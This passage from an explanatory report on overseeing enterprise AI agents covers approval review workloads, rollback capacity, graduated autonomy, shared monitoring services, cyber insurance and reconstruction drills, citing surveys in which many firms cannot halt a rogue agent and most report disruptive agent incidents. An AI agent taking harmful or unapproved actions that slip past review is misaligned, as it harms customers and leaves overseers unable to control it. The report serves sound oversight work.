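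The five reviewers would also see very few of the harmful actions. If irreversible actions are no more likely to be harmful than others, one harmful action would come up for approval every 20 days. Nearly all of the ten harmful actions a day would go ahead without approval, so the company would still need logs and some way to find errors, though it would have more time to repair the damage.

Many companies may not be able to undo or stop what their agents do. Economist Enterprise's *AI agents are breaking things and organisations know it* (2026) reports on a survey of 804 senior decision-makers at large companies that use agents. Only 30% said their company had robust, fully tested ways to roll back an agent's actions, and 43% said their company's recovery processes didn't cover every agent or type of incident. Rubrik, which supported the survey, sells software that undoes agents' mistakes.

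Other surveys found similar weaknesses. The research firm IDC (2026) found that 60% of security leaders lack basic controls for containing agents and that 35% can't shut down a rogue one. ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security staff, reported in *AI Pulse Poll reveals rampant uncertainty on enterprise landscape* (2026) that 56% of respondents didn't know how quickly they could halt an AI system after a security incident, and that 32% believed they could do it within an hour.

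Restricting agents also takes capacity, but this capacity is easier to build than the capacity to review their actions. A company has to set up and test rollback once for each system and retest it after major changes, while review work grows with every action. If the company can't yet undo a certain kind of action, it can treat that action as irreversible and require approval.

### Matching agents to reviewers

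A company could expand its use of agents only as fast as its ability to check them grows. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "graduated autonomy," in which an agent gets more access in stages and loses some of it after failures. *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance* (Markovic, 2026) reports similar advice from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, which interviewed 154 executives at 128 organizations. AWS recommends starting with human approval and treating the agent like a new hire on probation.

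This advice ties an agent's freedom to its own record, but a company could also tie the number of agents to its reviewers' time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* proposes a maximum load per reviewer. In the example, each agent's alerts take about 50 minutes of review a day, so five reviewers could support 47 agents. If they only had to approve irreversible actions, which make up 0.5% of all actions, each agent would need 12.5 minutes a day and they could support 192. A company that wanted more agents would have to hire reviewers, improve its detector or narrow the agents' permissions.

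Probation is a slow way to show that an agent rarely causes harm. To be 95% confident that an agent causes harm in fewer than 1 in 10,000 actions, reviewers would have to check about 30,000 randomly chosen actions and find nothing harmful. At two minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours. If the provider then replaced the underlying model, the company couldn't assume that the result still held.

Strict limits may also encourage employees to hide their agents. Markovic reports that some of the organizations AWS interviewed still use approval processes designed for six-month IT projects. When a two-week experiment has to wait a month for approval, some teams stop asking. The company would then have fewer approved agents, but its list of the agents in use would be less accurate.

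Fast decisions for low-risk uses would help. The bank Bradesco uses a short series of questions about whether a project involves personal data, whether it runs live or in batches, and whether a person must stay involved. The answers determine the project's risk level and controls. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend denying access to any agent that isn't in the company's registry. An email service that enforced this rule would stop a salesperson from connecting an unlisted agent, even if she had waited a long time for approval.

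In Economist Enterprise's survey, 90% of respondents said they were deploying agents faster than their security teams could evaluate or govern them. A company that waited for its reviewers to catch up might lose business to one that didn't. This is an argument for a legal limit on deployment that applies to all competitors, but a regulator would need a reliable way to measure each company's review capacity.

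### Sharing reviewers among firms

Small firms have the most to gain from shared staff, since staffing one position around the clock takes nearly five employees. DSIT and the Home Office found that 44% of businesses with fewer than ten employees already had an external cybersecurity provider, up from 39% a year earlier. In interviews, organizations with small teams said they valued having someone available at all hours.

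Managed detection and response is a service in which an outside team watches a customer's systems and deals with alerts. Published prices vary with the size of the customer:

| Service | Price per device per month | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Longwall Security, 500 devices | £16.57 | About £99,000 |
| Longwall Security, 100,000 devices | £2.23 | About £2.7 million |
| Expel's estimate of typical prices | $10–30 | From $50,000 for small businesses |
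| Huntress, 50 devices | $8.99 | About $5,400 |

The first two prices come from Longwall Security's *Managed Detection & Response Pricing* (2026), a list for UK public bodies, and exclude a temporary discount for large customers. The third comes from Expel's *How much does managed detection and response cost?* The consulting firm Inventive HQ lists the Huntress price, which has a minimum of 50 devices for customers who buy directly. A wholesaler buying directly for 20 computers would pay for 50, or about $22 a month for each of its 20.

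These prices pay for little staff time. At the £180 an hour that Longwall charges for a remote consultant, £16.57 pays for five and a half minutes a month. Analysts probably cost less, but each agent in the example needs 50 minutes of alert review a day. A service that reviewed agents' actions at similar prices would have to automate nearly all the work, so it would miss the same things as other automated review.

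Outside analysts also don't know each customer's business, so the service would mainly catch problems that look alike at every company, such as a login from a new address. It could send questions about particular customers back to the wholesaler. A trade association could write rules for its members, such as confirming a new delivery address before the first delivery, so that each firm wouldn't have to come up with its own.

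Government agencies could offer some of this help for free, but their capacity is limited too. SC Media's *CISA unimpeded by recent cuts, official says* reports that CISA lost more than a thousand staff and almost $500 million in funding, although the official described it as highly functional.

Insurers can also raise standards by charging careless firms more. DSIT and the Home Office found that 47% of UK businesses have some insurance against cyber risks, mostly as part of a wider policy. One charity said cover would be "prohibitively expensive" without Cyber Essentials. An interviewee in IAPP's *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape* said he was starting to see insurers look for human review of AI-assisted messages to clients, and for logging and auditing of AI outputs.

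Demand for AI insurance seems strong. IT Brew's *How to prepare as cyberinsurers incorporate AI risks* (2025) cites a Geneva Association survey of 600 business insurance decision-makers, in which more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks. More than two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it.

Insurers may prefer to avoid the risk. According to Kovrr's *Does cyber insurance cover AI incidents*, three standard clauses that exclude generative AI from cover became available on 1 January. *When a Cyber Loss Has No Conventional Hacker* (2026), by the law firm Morgan Lewis, notes that insurers have little data on losses from autonomous systems and that a fault in one shared platform could lead to claims from many customers at once.

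Morgan Lewis adds that an expensive decision by a system that works as designed may not look like a cyber loss, so the wholesaler's cyber policy might not cover the pallet. Insurers could collect better data by requiring customers to keep logs and report agents' errors, but until then they can't easily tell which controls justify lower premiums.

### A drill to test capacity

A deployer can quickly write a policy on overseeing agents, so a regulator or customer needs better evidence that anyone follows it. One large real estate company told interviewers for DSIT and the Home Office that it requires new suppliers to have Cyber Essentials Plus, a certificate that includes an outside technical test and so is "not just self-reported."

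For agents, the test could be a reconstruction drill:

1. An examiner picks a change at random from a system where agents work, such as an address that changed two months ago. If she picked from the agents' own log, she would never find an action missing from it.
2. She starts a timer and asks the deployer who or what made the change, on whose authority, which request led to it, what the agent read, and whether anyone approved or reviewed it.
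3. She compares the answers with evidence from outside the log, such as the customer's copy of the email.
4. She asks the deployer to show, on a test record, that it can stop the agent and undo the change.
5. She writes down how long each step took, what was missing and whether the deployer needed its provider's help.

The wholesaler might finish in ten minutes if its agent had its own account and had saved the email's number with the change. It might need days if it had to request records from the provider, and with the shared account it might never finish.

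A few drills can expose serious weaknesses but can't prove that a deployer is reliable. If a deployer reconstructs all 20 of 20 randomly chosen actions, the examiner can be 95% confident that it would fail less than 14% of the time. Getting that figure below 5% would take 59 successes in a row. The examiner should include some actions close to the end of the retention period, because recent ones are the easiest to trace.

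US financial regulation already has a similar requirement for dealers in swaps, which are agreements between two parties to exchange payments, such as a fixed interest rate for a variable one. eCFR's *§ 23.202 Daily trading records* requires dealers to keep all the information needed for "a comprehensive and accurate trade reconstruction" of each swap, and to be able to search their records by transaction and by the other party. eCFR's *§ 23.203 Records; retention and inspection* gives dealers based outside the United States 72 hours to deliver requested records to the US regulator.

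Dealers found this difficult at first. *Swaps Industry Vexed by Trade Reconstruction Requirements* (Flanagan, 2014) describes a related rule as requiring firms to rebuild a swap's history, from the first conversations to the end of the contract, within 72 hours of a request. Recorded phone calls were a particular problem. An agent's work is already digital, so it should be easier to search. But swap dealers are large financial firms, and their experience doesn't show that a wholesaler could meet the same standard.

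Large customers could require the drill in their contracts, as many already do with security certificates. A small supplier with ten large customers might then face ten drills a year, so it would be cheaper for one independent examiner to run the drill and issue a certificate that all ten accept.

The drill tests whether a deployer can list its agents, record their actions and retrieve the records. A company could pass it without having reviewed any agent's work. To test review, the examiner could plant a harmless error, with a senior manager's agreement, and measure its dwell time, or how long the staff take to notice it. Economist Enterprise found that 95% of organizations have targets for recovery time, but nearly half of those targets are informal or loosely defined. Many companies would therefore be measuring their performance for the first time.

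### Where evidence stops and judgment begins

The evidence supports narrowing permissions over adding reviewers, because an agent can't misuse access it doesn't have, even when nobody is watching. It also supports including logs in the basic price, since victims of attacks have lacked logs that cost extra. There is much less evidence for limiting the number of agents per reviewer or for reconstruction drills. Both follow from the workload calculations and the known weaknesses of self-reporting, but they still need trials to show whether they reduce harm.

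Even with better evidence, someone would still have to decide how much error is acceptable. In the 200-agent example, reviewers who work through the detector's alerts spend about 18 hours for each harmful action they catch. Reviewers who check irreversible actions before approving them spend about 833 hours for each harmful one they stop, assuming that harm is no more common among those actions than among others and that the reviewers never miss it. If an hour of review costs $40, the company pays about $700 to catch a harmful action through alerts and about $33,000 to stop a harmful irreversible action through approvals.

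Paying $33,000 to prevent an error makes sense if the error would send $200,000 to a thief, but not if it would send a customer the wrong brochure. Many cases are less clear, and whether to pay may depend on who bears the loss. A company that uses agents to save money can reasonably accept more mistakes in its own records. It has less justification for accepting mistakes that lose a customer's goods or wrongly reject a job applicant, because those people did not agree to the risk.

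Slow adoption also delays benefits. An agent that no one is watching can answer a customer at midnight, and a small firm may survive because an agent handles its paperwork. The cybersecurity agencies' preference for reversibility over efficiency is a judgment about how much these benefits matter, made by organizations whose job is to prevent harm.

According to Economist Enterprise, 98% of the organizations surveyed had already had a disruptive incident involving an agent, and nine in ten expected more, yet they continued to deploy agents. Without knowing how much harm the incidents did, or who bore it, we cannot tell whether these organizations were reckless or had correctly judged that the benefits outweighed the harm.
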